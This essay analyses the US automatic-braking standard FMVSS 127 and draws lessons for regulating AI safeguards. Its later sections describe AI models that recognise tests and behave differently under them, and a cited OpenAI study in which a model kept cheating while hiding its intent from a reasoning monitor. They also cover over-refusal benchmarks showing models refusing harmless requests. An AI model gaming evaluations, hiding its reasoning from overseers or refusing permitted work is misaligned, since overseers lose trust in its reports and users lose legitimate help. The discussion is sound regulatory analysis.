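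The software must decide before then whether to brake, and in 1.7 seconds the car ahead may turn off or the driver may steer around it. Carmakers therefore argued that higher test speeds would cause more unneeded braking.

Small delays in braking matter because a car loses most of its speed at the end of a stop. A car doing 80 km/h that begins full braking a tenth of a second too late will have 2.2 metres too little room to stop, and will hit the target at about 22 km/h. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's own tests of three vehicles, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A carmaker with that much variation has to aim to brake earlier than is physically necessary, so that even its latest braking is early enough.

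The 100 km/h runs are easier than they look because the robot also brakes. Its 0.4 *g* of braking alone would take about 98 metres to stop the car, so AEB still has to add most of the force. If the carmaker relies on the pedal press to trigger that extra force, the warning must come at least 2.6 seconds before impact, which allows one second for the robot to act and 1.6 for the stop. A carmaker can also let AEB brake without waiting for the pedal.

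### One failed run is enough

A car fails if it touches the target in any run. Carmakers asked for the more forgiving rules that NHTSA uses elsewhere, such as in its consumer rating programme, which has passed cars that succeed in five runs out of seven.

NHTSA refused to allow repeated attempts in FMVSS 127. Its older brake standard, FMVSS 135, allows several because a human driver presses the pedal and may need three or four stops to get the best performance from the brakes. That reason does not apply to FMVSS 127, where a robot or the car itself does the braking. The agency also observed that repeats would not fix some of the problems carmakers had raised, because a slippery track or a badly aimed headlamp affects every run at that site in the same way.

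This answers only part of the objection. Even with no human involved, the sensors and software can respond differently to the same scene. In NHTSA's 2023 research, one car avoided the braking vehicle in two of five runs.

The cost of a no-failure rule is easy to calculate. FMVSS 127 lists 20 combinations of scenario, speed band, light and driver braking, leaving aside the tests for unneeded braking. Suppose NHTSA runs each of them once, and a car passes any single run 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all 20 is

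0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So this very reliable car has an 18% chance of failing. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need to succeed in about 99.74% of runs, or all but one in 390.

More forgiving rules protect the good car, but they protect a mediocre one too:

| Rule, applied to 20 scenarios | Car that passes 99% of runs | Car that passes 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, no failures | 82% chance of passing | 12% |
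| Two passes needed, one repeat allowed | 99% | 57% |
| Five passes out of seven | More than 99% | 59% |

The figures are only a guide, because real failures would cluster in the hardest scenarios, but they show what NHTSA gained by refusing. A car that hits the target in one run out of ten will almost certainly fail NHTSA's test but would probably pass under either of the other rules.

Carmakers meet a no-failure rule by building in a margin of safety, whose size they choose. They also worried that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed, since the standard sets no maximum number of runs. NHTSA replied that any limit would be arbitrary and that it would not count a failure caused by wear, but that promise is in the preamble and not in the rule itself. A regulator that wants a no-failure rule would do better to specify the number of runs in the rule, because the chance of failing depends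 on that number as well as on the car.

### Whether carmakers can meet the standard

The Alliance's best evidence that the rule was impracticable came from NHTSA's own tests. No car in the agency's 2020 research met all the requirements. In tests of braking for another vehicle, from 64 km/h upwards, fewer than half of the cars avoided contact in every run, and only two models did so at 72 km/h. Pedestrian AEB failed more than a quarter of the runs even at 16 km/h, and no car passed every run in the dark at 65 km/h.

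NHTSA answered that carmakers had not designed these cars to meet the new standard and that AEB had improved markedly since 2020. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in 2024. One of the best cars in NHTSA's 2023 tests cost less than the market average, which suggested that compliance would not need expensive parts. Carmakers also had until 2029 to comply.

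NHTSA overstated its evidence when it wrote that one tested car had been able to meet the requirements. According to the same reply, the car avoided contact in every test of both kinds except three of its five runs behind a braking vehicle, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. That is very close, since a car braking at 0.9 *g* would need only about 11 centimetres more to avoid a stationary target that it would otherwise hit at 5 km/h. But the car still fails under a rule that allows no failures. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that for every scenario at least one car could avoid contact.

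Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. A pedestrian hit at 5 mph (8 km/h) or less has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious one or worse. NHTSA calculated that the allowance would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death nationwide each year, a loss it valued at $179 million.

The proposal would also have helped carmakers less than they suggested. Slowing from 10 km/h to zero at 0.9 *g* takes only 44 centimetres, which a car doing 80 km/h covers in 0.02 seconds. Allowing a low-speed impact would therefore barely delay the point at which the system must start braking. It would mainly have forgiven narrow failures like the one in NHTSA's tests, and allowing repeat runs could do that without accepting that cars may hit people.

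The Alliance was right on one point, which concerned the test with a child behind parked cars. NHTSA had meant to leave one metre between the side of the test car and the parked vehicles, but the permitted errors in positioning could add up and reduce this to 75 centimetres. For a car 1.57 metres wide, this cut the time to recognise the child and start braking from 0.35 seconds to 0.15, which the Alliance considered too short for any AEB system. NHTSA checked the calculation, agreed and rewrote the measurements. Before publishing a test, its drafters should set every tolerance to its worst value at once and check whether the test is still the one they intended.

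Later evidence supports the carmakers on timing, since model year 2025 cars still had trouble at high speed and in low light. The fast improvement that NHTSA relied on in 2024 was in a daylight test at 70 km/h, and performance in harder scenarios improved more slowly. A regulator setting a technology-forcing standard should look for a trend in the hardest test, because that test determines when products can comply.

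### How the UN regulation differs

UN Regulation No. 152 also sets track tests, but it requires less at high speed and allows some failures. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft that would require AEB on all new light vehicles by November 2028, reproduces the regulation's current text.

| For passenger cars | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation No. 152 |
|---|---|---|
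| Fastest test towards a vehicle | 100 km/h with driver braking, 80 km/h without | 60 km/h |
| Fastest test towards a pedestrian | 65 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Contact with the target | Never | Allowed above about 40 km/h, at up to 35 km/h in the 60 km/h test |
| Pedestrian tests in the dark | Yes | No |
| Cyclist tests | No | Yes |
| Failed runs | None | One repeat per scenario |
| Off switch | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed at 10 km/h or less |

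Under the UN regulation, a normally loaded car must avoid a collision at 42 km/h, but it may hit the target at up to 25 km/h in a 50 km/h test and up to 35 km/h in a 60 km/h test. A car that brakes at 0.9 *g* can meet all three limits if it begins full braking about 0.6 to 0.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit the target. The required braking time is therefore about the same whatever the speed, while FMVSS 127 requires earlier braking as the speed rises.

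The UN approach gives up some safety for that extra time, though less than you might expect from the impact speeds. A car that slows from 60 to 35 km/h has lost two-thirds of its kinetic energy, but it can still kill a pedestrian.

Under the UN rules, testers run each scenario twice. If one run fails, they may repeat it once, and the car passes the scenario if it succeeds twice. A limit on the total number of failed runs prevents a car from passing if it needs a repeat in every scenario. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA, the international carmakers' association, argued for a statistical treatment of failed runs, but the UN working party at first left out the paragraph on them. Governments later adopted rules on the number of runs and the assessment of failures, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) describes as a way to make the test procedure more robust.

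The two systems may move closer together. A meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs shows that Germany has proposed work on pedestrian AEB at night. GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS* (2026) records that Germany and Japan proposed an informal group to revise the regulation in January 2026, and that the working party approved the proposal.

The choice between them depends on how the regulator responds to a failed test. In Europe a chance failure could keep a good car off the market, while an American carmaker can explain a failed test before any recall. A strict pass mark is easier to defend when the regulator has other ways to tell whether a failure was due to chance or to a bad product.

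### Which parts carry over to AI

FMVSS 127 defines success as an event that anyone can observe and leaves the method to the maker, and both features transfer well to rules for AI agents. One such rule could require that no money leaves the dummy bank account mentioned earlier without a person's approval. The developer could meet this requirement with a separate program, a trained behavior in the model or a restriction in the payment software.

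The freedom to choose a method matters more for AI than for cars, because the methods change faster. Anthropic's first misuse filters checked requests and answers separately, and a later version checked them together. If a rule had prescribed the first design, the company would have needed the regulator's permission to change it.

An objective test is harder to write for a chatbot than for a car's brakes. Two laboratories can agree that a car touched a mannequin, but they may disagree on whether an answer about viruses would help a terrorist. A regulator can reduce the disagreement by having experts classify the test requests in advance and excluding the ones they dispute, though this also excludes the cases where filters most often go wrong. The test must also fix the conditions that affect the result, as the US braking rule, FMVSS 127, does for friction and light. For a chatbot, these include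 the model version, the operator's instructions and the number of times the tester asks each question, since the same question can get different answers.

A no-failure rule does not transfer. A filter faces far more varied inputs than a car on a track, and with enough requests it will miss one. Suppose a regulator wants filters that block at least 99% of a defined kind of dangerous request. It could send 299 requests and allow no misses, or send 628 and allow two. A filter that only just reaches 99% has about a 5% chance of passing either test, so both are equally hard on a weak product. They treat a good one differently:

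| Test | Filter that blocks 99% | Filter that blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 requests, no misses | 5% chance of passing | 74% |
| 628 requests, at most two misses | 5% | 97% |

The larger test with a small allowance is better for everyone, and it adds little cost because a few hundred more chatbot requests are much cheaper than a few hundred more track runs. Both calculations assume a random sample of the kind of requests the rule covers, and they describe only single requests. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts against the better filter would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the regulator would need a separate test with skilled and persistent attackers.

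The malfunction warning needs to change for chatbots. When AEB fails, the car warns the driver and keeps going, because stopping in traffic would be dangerous. If a misuse filter fails, warning the user would help the person the filter was meant to stop, so the warning should go to the developer and perhaps the regulator. The rule should also state what the chatbot does while a safeguard is not working. It could refuse weapons-related requests until the filter works again, but it should still reply to a suicidal user if its crisis protocol fails.

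The ban on off switches raises a similar question about who the user is. A driver usually wants to avoid a crash, so NHTSA could treat the few who would disable AEB as a minor problem. A person seeking weapon instructions would always switch off an AI system's filter. Vaccine researchers, the closest equivalent of the police exception, may have good reason to work without the filter, but the developer would have to verify who they are.

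### When the product can learn the test

FMVSS 127 is public, so a carmaker can practise every test for years. This does little harm, because a system that reliably stops for the dummy car in the published scenarios will mostly stop for real cars too. NHTSA may also test a car's approach to a stopped vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, and a car that passes at 78 and 80 km/h will nearly always pass at 79.

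A chatbot's filter may block a question in English but miss it in another language or inside a piece of fiction. If the regulator publishes its test requests, the developer can train the filter on them, and the score will rise whether or not the filter has improved on anything else. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since public test sets easily end up in training data.

Volkswagen did intend to cheat. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation saying that the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them in ordinary traffic.

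NHTSA wrote FMVSS 127 with this kind of trick in mind. Until the final approach begins, the tester may drive the car at any speed, in any direction and on any surface, for any length of time. Carmakers read this as letting testers wear the car out, but NHTSA explained that its purpose was to stop carmakers from designing AEB to recognise the start of a test. The UN regulation addresses the problem more directly. It forbids the system to switch off or "unreasonably switch the control strategy" when conditions differ from those of the test, and it allows testers to check the car outside the standard conditions.

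An AI rule could borrow both ideas. Testers could use ordinary accounts, hold unrelated conversations first and make the dangerous request at an unpredictable point. A ban on behaving differently under test would be harder to enforce for AI than it was against Volkswagen, where investigators could look for the software responsible. As Needham and colleagues' results suggest, a model may learn to recognise tests during training, without anyone programming it to. The regulator would have to prohibit the result, for example by limiting how much worse a safeguard may perform in disguised tests than in the official one.

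The choice of what to measure matters too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning showed an intent to cheat on its tasks. The model went on cheating but learned to hide its intent. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but much of the change was in what the model wrote.

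If a rule required AI agents to show no sign of planning to evade human approval, and inspectors checked this by reading the agents' reasoning, developers would have an incentive to train the signs away. Inspectors could then lose their best warning of the evasion itself. A safer rule would cover what the agent does, such as not moving money without approval. Inspectors could still read the reasoning for clues, as long as passing does not depend on it.

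Keeping the test secret would prevent companies from training their systems on it. But it would create a legal problem, at least in a country with a rule like the US requirement for objective terms, because companies must be able to find out what they have to achieve. A workable compromise is to publish the kinds of request, the method for writing and grading them, the pass mark and a set of examples, while keeping the test requests private and replacing them regularly. FMVSS 127 similarly publishes a range of speeds and lets the tester pick one. For AI, the hidden part has to be much larger, and somebody has to keep writing new requests for as long as the rule is in force.

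## Limiting false activations

A car that braked hard at every shadow could pass all the stopping tests in FMVSS 127, because they only require that the car not touch the target. A braking rule must therefore also limit braking when there is no danger. Carmakers say this conflicts with the stopping requirements, because a car tested at higher speeds must brake earlier, when its software has less information about what the car ahead will do.

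NHTSA limits false activations through two track tests in the standard and through its power to investigate cars on the road and order a recall if their braking is dangerous. Most of the public evidence on phantom braking comes from these investigations.

### Phantom braking in NHTSA's files

The best-known case of false braking turned out not to involve AEB. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, after owners reported sudden braking with nothing ahead. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, this happened only when the driver was using adaptive cruise control or Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving driver-assistance systems. The agency called the alleged defect "separate and distinct" from AEB, which monitors the road all the time and gives a warning when it activates.

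In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) at highway speed in one to three seconds. That is a deceleration between 0.15 *g*, which is gentle braking, and 0.9 *g*, which is emergency braking. Many owners reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and some of its complaint and field data matched that timing. It released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

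When NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, it had 1,182 complaints from owners and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 in total after removing duplicates. None recorded a crash or an injury. The agency cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" as a reason for closing the case, but added that closing it was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA had 106 complaints and 412 reports from Honda, or 475 in total after removing duplicates, and three of these alleged a crash. The number of injuries is unclear because the summary table lists three injury incidents with eight people hurt, but the text mentions only two injury reports.

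Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. NHTSA opened the case in March 2024 and moved it to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage, in January 2025. At that point, it had not decided whether the vehicles were defective.

A larger Honda investigation began with NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), which listed 278 complaints and six crashes among about 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs. When the agency upgraded the case in 2024, it added later model years, bringing the total to about 3 million vehicles. By then NHTSA had identified 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents as possibly related to the alleged defect. Injuries can outnumber crashes because hard braking can hurt people in the car even without a collision.

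Heavy trucks, which FMVSS 127 does not cover, have had similar problems. NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks whose AEB may misidentify an object and stop the truck (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). Its letter to the manufacturer, *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), cites 32 reports.

Some false activations are easy to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* describes a Tesla software communication error that could falsely set off both warnings and AEB. Tesla recalled 11,728 cars in October 2021 and fixed them with an over-the-air update, according to Justia's *Tesla Model Y 2021*.

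Drivers in Europe still complain of false braking, even though cars there are approved before sale. Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) reported on 30 June that drivers had brought a group action before a court in Aix-en-Provence, France. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'*, reported that eleven drivers were involved and that the Transport Ministry was investigating possible software or sensor faults. The court has not yet tested the drivers' claims.

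### Why complaints do not give a rate

It is tempting to divide complaints by vehicles and compare the results:

| Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Complaints per 1,000 vehicles | All reports per 1,000 vehicles, without duplicates | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (2026) | 1,182 | 1.70 | 37.3 | 0 |
| Honda Insight and Passport (2025) | 106 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V (2022) | 278 | 0.16 | Not yet known | 6 |
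| Freightliner and Western Star trucks (2026) | 32 | 0.13 | Not given | Not given |

The Teslas did almost five times worse than the Honda Insight and Passport on complaints to NHTSA, and 23 times worse when manufacturers' reports were included. The gap widens because Tesla held about 22 reports for every complaint that reached NHTSA, while Honda held about four. Tesla owners may report problems to the company more readily, or the two companies may count reports differently. Either way, complaints to NHTSA are not a fixed share of false activations, so they cannot show which car brakes falsely more often.

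Publicity also raises the number of complaints. NHTSA had 314 complaints, or 0.45 per 1,000 cars, when it opened the Tesla case. Almost three-quarters of the final total arrived afterwards, although Tesla released its updates within weeks. NHTSA noted that complaints rose around the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage.

A complaint is also one driver's interpretation of an event. AEB may have reacted to a real danger that the driver never noticed, or the driver may have blamed AEB for something cruise control did. Complaints per vehicle are not adjusted for distance travelled, which matters when one group has been on the road for five years and another for two.

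Complaints can miss nearly all false activations. If each of the 695,000 Teslas drove 20,000 km a year and braked falsely once every 100,000 km, there would be 139,000 false activations a year. The 1,182 complaints that NHTSA received in more than four years would then represent about 0.2% of the false activations in that period.

Complaints are still useful for finding a fault and learning what it looks like. The Tesla complaints pointed to shadows and highway speeds, which an engineer can investigate. Complaints also help to rank severity, which reverses the order by number of complaints, because the Teslas had far more complaints but no crashes.

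### Two tests for unneeded braking

FMVSS 127 includes two scenarios in which the car must not brake on its own. In the steel trench plate test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat in its lane, like those that cover holes at roadworks. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 millimetres thick. Steel reflects radio waves strongly, so a radar that cannot judge height well can register the plate as an obstacle.

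In the pass-through test, the test car drives down an empty lane between two dummy cars, which stand 4.5 metres apart in the lanes on either side. A system that misjudges the test car's path may mistake one of them for a car ahead.

The tester lifts off the accelerator when the car gives a collision warning or at a time to collision of 2.1 seconds, whichever comes first. At 80 km/h, 2.1 seconds is 47 metres before the plate. In some runs the tester also brakes manually at 1.1 seconds. The car fails if AEB adds more than 0.25 *g* to the tester's braking.

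Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, wanted a limit of zero because passengers can feel braking at 0.25 *g* and it might confuse the driver. NHTSA replied that instruments can't easily distinguish very light braking from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and that braking below the limit is unlikely to cause a crash. A simple calculation supports the second point. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, braking at 0.25 *g* closes the gap by less than 3 metres before they respond, while braking at 0.9 *g* closes it by 10 metres. At 80 km/h, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 44 metres.

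Most industry comments opposed the tests. The Automotive Safety Council, which represents suppliers, argued that a carmaker could program a car to pass any specific false activation test, and that this was why Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, did not have one. It added that current sensors no longer had the weaknesses the tests targeted. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and MEMA, another suppliers' group, objected that two scenarios are a poor guide to false activations on real roads.

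NHTSA accepted that the tests were "by no means comprehensive" but still wanted a minimum standard to stop known faults from returning in new designs. It also agreed with Porsche that the UN regulation's scenarios on bends and turns were realistic, but left them out because a regulation cannot test everything.

NHTSA did not really answer the point about programming systems to pass the tests. Training for the stopping tests does little harm, because the skill carries over to real cars, but learning to ignore a steel plate does not teach a system to ignore shadows or bridges. The two false-activation tests are worth keeping as a check against old faults, but passing them gives a buyer almost no information about how often the car will brake for no reason.

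Test driving can show how often a system brakes falsely. If a carmaker drives 300,000 km without a false activation, it can be 95% confident that the system brakes falsely less than once per 100,000 km, by the formula used earlier for deaths (*T* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*). Ten cars could cover that distance in a few months, whereas a similar test for deaths takes more than a billion kilometres. Someone would have to review video of each activation to decide whether the danger was real, and the route would have to resemble ordinary driving. NHTSA did not propose such a test.

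### The alternatives NHTSA rejected

NHTSA asked for comments on two replacements for the track tests. One would require manufacturers to keep documents showing that they had followed recognised engineering standards to prevent false braking. The agency named ISO 26262, on faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for a car.

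Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this because they thought engineers could best prevent false activations during development. Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict and document every false activation in advance. Fiat Chrysler (FCA) argued that a safety standard should judge the vehicle at the test site, and that the regulator does not need to know how a company developed it. Consumer Reports and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety would have accepted documents only in addition to tests.

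NHTSA kept the tests. It thought that using such standards in good faith probably makes cars safer, but noted that it can already request the documents when it questions a manufacturer's certification or investigates a defect.

The other alternative was to make cars record AEB activations. NHTSA gave the example of recording events that slowed the car by more than 20 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, supported recording, as did IIHS. The board warned that without the data, investigators would struggle to tell whether AEB had activated in a crash.

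Bosch, a major supplier, replied that a recorder cannot show whether the system's decision was reasonable given what its sensors detected. Volkswagen said that in most cases a reviewer would need camera images to judge this, and that most current vehicles lack the processing power and storage to keep them. Others raised privacy concerns. NHTSA dropped the idea, but left open the possibility of revising its general rules on crash recorders later.

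The technical objections were reasonable, and NHTSA's example would also have missed milder events, including many like those in the Tesla complaints. But when NHTSA decided in May 2024 not to collect data on AEB activations, it gave up a source of evidence about false braking. In November 2024 it told carmakers that it knew of no data that could show whether its standard would increase false braking. It could have required a smaller set of records from a sample of vehicles, such as the number of activations and how often the driver pressed the accelerator to cancel one.

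### Whether a stricter standard causes more false braking

The Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen argued in 2024 that avoiding all contact would lead to more false activations. Toyota pointed out that engineers can design a system to account for bends and parked cars, but no system can detect what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen gave the example of a pedestrian who stops or steps aside after the car has begun to brake. The Alliance warned that a car might have to react within 0.35 seconds, faster than the driver behind it, who might then run into it.

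NHTSA called these fears largely speculative because the carmakers had offered no data on how many more false activations to expect. It added that a driver who keeps the legal distance would not hit the car ahead, and that about half of all vehicles on the road would have compliant AEB within six years, so many following cars would brake automatically too. The standard also allows a system to release the brakes when the danger passes, or not to brake after the driver steers or accelerates sharply.

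The agency's cost estimate assumes that false activations will be as common under the new standard as in existing cars. That may not hold, because the standard requires earlier braking. The Honda record gives a rough idea of whether an error in this assumption could change the result. The 93 injury incidents among about 3 million vehicles come to 31 per million, or about 465 for the roughly 15 million light vehicles sold in a year. If only a tenth of such injuries were reported to NHTSA or Honda, the true figure would be about 4,650. The agency expects the standard to prevent 24,321 injuries over the lifetime of each year's vehicles.

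False activations would have to be several times more harmful than in the Honda case to cancel the benefit of automatic emergency braking. This estimate could be off in either direction. NHTSA investigated these Hondas because they had many complaints, which makes them worse than average, but they had been on the road for only part of their lives, so their lifetime harm would be higher.

The Alliance also objected to leaving false activations to recalls. It compared false activations to early airbags, which inflated with enough force to hurt some occupants. NHTSA changed the airbag standard instead of blaming manufacturers for a side effect of complying with it. NHTSA answered that the force was inherent in the old airbags, while false braking is an engineering failure. It considered airbag inflators that burst and threw out debris a closer comparison.

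Each side is partly right. With a given set of sensors, a system that must catch more dangers will also react to more harmless things, as the Alliance said, and engineers cannot avoid that completely. But better sensors and software can reduce both kinds of error, so the trade-off is not fixed as the airbag's force was. NHTSA's November 2026 proposal to delay the standard asks for data on false braking and on the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests the agency is now less sure that carmakers can make these improvements before the deadline.

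### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

An annoying safeguard can lose public support even if it works. Most 1974-model cars had an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front passenger had fastened their belts. NHTSA's standard let carmakers choose between the interlock and protection that needed no action from the occupant, such as airbags, and nearly all chose the interlock.

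The seat belt interlock raised belt use. Leon Robertson of IIHS observed drivers in traffic and found that about 59% of those in 1974 cars with the interlock wore a belt, compared with about 28% in 1973 cars with only a buzzer and a light. But a bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Many owners disabled the system or fastened the belt permanently behind the seat.

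Within about a year, Congress passed a law, signed in October 1974, that barred NHTSA from requiring the interlock or accepting it as a way to comply with a standard. The law set the same limits on belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds, though carmakers could still fit longer reminders voluntarily. In 2012 Congress let manufacturers use interlocks to meet a standard, but NHTSA still may not require them. In the early 1980s, before states began requiring people to wear seat belts, only about 14% of American drivers wore them.

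Drivers don't notice AEB on most trips, but the seat belt interlock made every driver buckle up before the car would start, including the many who saw no danger in short trips. False activations from faulty seat sensors added to the annoyance, but the interlock would have been unpopular without them. A regulator should therefore count all the interruptions a safeguard causes, not only the mistaken ones.

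Among AI safeguards, human confirmation is the most like the seat-belt interlock, since an AI agent may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. Users respond by choosing "Always Allow", much as car owners got around the interlock by buckling the belt behind the seat. A misuse filter is more like AEB for most people, who never trigger it, but it can repeatedly interrupt a biologist's legitimate work, as an interlock would.

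### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal benchmarks are sets of harmless requests that an AI model might wrongly refuse. An early one, *XSTest* (Paul Röttger and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe questions that contain alarming words (for example, how to "kill", or stop, a running Python program) and 200 similar questions that are unsafe. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the safe questions outright.

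*OR-Bench* (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, is much larger. It contains about 80,000 harmless requests, which AI models produced by rewriting harmful ones on similar subjects, and 600 harmful requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Carmakers describe the same trade-off. A rule that tested only for dangerous answers would push developers towards making models that refuse both kinds of request.

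These benchmarks have the same weakness as the steel plate test, since a model trained on the published questions may still refuse a real nurse's question about overdoses. They also weight every question equally, though some kinds of questions are far more common in real use. They suit the purpose NHTSA gave its own tests, to stop known faults from returning.

To measure false activations in everyday use, a developer can run the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything and count the flags, as Anthropic has done. This is far easier than driving a car 300,000 km to test its automatic braking. To show with 95% confidence that the filter would block fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests, the developer needs a random sample of 3,000 harmless requests with no flags, or a somewhat larger sample with a few.

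The sample has to include the people the filter is most likely to block. Suppose a chatbot blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, all of them among the 1% that concern biology. The average looks tolerable, but the chatbot blocks half of the harmless biology requests. Claude Fable 5's first biology filter came close to this pattern. Anthropic loosened it about two months after the release, but researchers had no regulator to complain to in the meantime.

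### Adults mistaken for children

Age checks concentrate their errors too, mostly on young adults. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests facial age estimation software, found in 2024 that the best program was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on visa photos. If errors follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about four years. The number of mistakes then depends on the service's pass mark:

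| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds let in | 21-year-olds blocked | 30-year-olds blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 31% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1% | 84% | 11% |

Raising the pass mark to 25 keeps out nearly all 16-year-olds, but most 21-year-olds have to prove their age in another way. The figures are illustrative, since real errors vary with lighting, camera and the user's appearance.

After Roblox, an online games platform, began requiring facial age checks for chat in January 2026, *Wired* reported that the checks had placed some adults in teenage groups and some children in adult groups. OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages from how they use the service and treats them as minors when it is unsure. Adults treated as minors can restore full access by taking a selfie for an outside verification company.

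That second check makes a high false-block rate easier to accept, provided that it is quick and works. But it requires adults who wanted privacy to hand over a photo or an identity document. A rule that limits false blocks should therefore count how many adults give up at the second check as well as how many pass it. A driver whose car brakes for no reason has no equivalent check and can only override the braking with the accelerator.

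### Most blocks are mistakes when harm is rare

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it blocks something. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the filter blocks about 50,000 of them.

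The filter blocks about 50,095 requests, and 95 of those blocks are correct. That is about 1 in 500. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When harm is rare, the result depends mostly on *f*:

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks |
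|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 1 in 527 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 in 506 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 1 in 54 |
| 95% | 0.005% | 1 in 6 |

Cutting false blocks to a tenth makes the share of blocks that are correct almost ten times larger, while catching 99% of harmful requests instead of 95% barely changes it. For half of all blocks to be correct, the filter could block only about one in every 105,000 harmless requests.

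American drivers had almost 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019, about one for every 1.5 million miles driven. If AEB prevents half of these crashes and activates falsely once every 100,000 miles, there will be about 30 false activations for each crash it prevents. Most drivers would accept that, as long as nearly all the false activations only startle them.

Whether 500 false blocks for each correct one is too many depends on how much harm a false block does and how much a correct block prevents. If each false block wastes five minutes, the filter in the example wastes more than 40 hours for every harmful request it stops. That loss is justified if the request had a real chance of leading to a biological attack, but not if the filter was looking for rude jokes. Evidence on whether the blocked help would have made an attack more likely therefore matters as much as the filter's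 accuracy.

Closing an account or calling the police because of one flag would be unreasonable when 526 of every 527 people flagged had done nothing wrong. Having staff read every flag would also take about 1,670 hours for the 50,095 blocked requests in the example, at two minutes each.

A second classifier that reads only the flagged requests can reduce false blocks. If it again recognises 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 500 harmless requests remain blocked, so roughly 1 block in 6.5 is correct. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may misjudge the same question about viruses, which would make the gain smaller. AEB similarly warns first and brakes hard only when the evidence is stronger.

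### Writing a limit for AI

NHTSA could accept weak tests for false braking because it can order recalls and because carmakers have a strong incentive to fix a fault that their own customers experience. The agency cited that incentive when it defended the rule.

AI developers also lose customers when they block too much. But if a law penalizes them for each harmful answer and not for false blocks, their safest course is to refuse, especially in fields with few paying users. Few regulators can order a developer to correct a filter that blocks too much. An AI rule therefore needs a stronger limit on false activations than FMVSS 127 has.

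The limit on false activations should apply to the same version of the filter that passes the test for harmful requests. Otherwise, a developer could submit a strict version for one test and a lenient one for the other. One limit should cover ordinary traffic, and another should cover requests from people who work legitimately in the field. A short public list of requests that earlier versions wrongly blocked would serve the same purpose as NHTSA's two false-activation scenarios, and every new version would have to handle those requests correctly.

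Recording activations, which NHTSA rejected, suits chatbots better than cars. Bosch objected that a recorder cannot show whether the system's decision was reasonable. A text filter bases its decision almost entirely on the conversation, so a reviewer can read the conversation and judge the decision. Storage costs little, but privacy is a bigger problem than in cars because people tell chatbots about their health and their fears. Trained reviewers could check a small random sample with names removed, and the developer could delete the sample after a set period and give the regulator only the totals.

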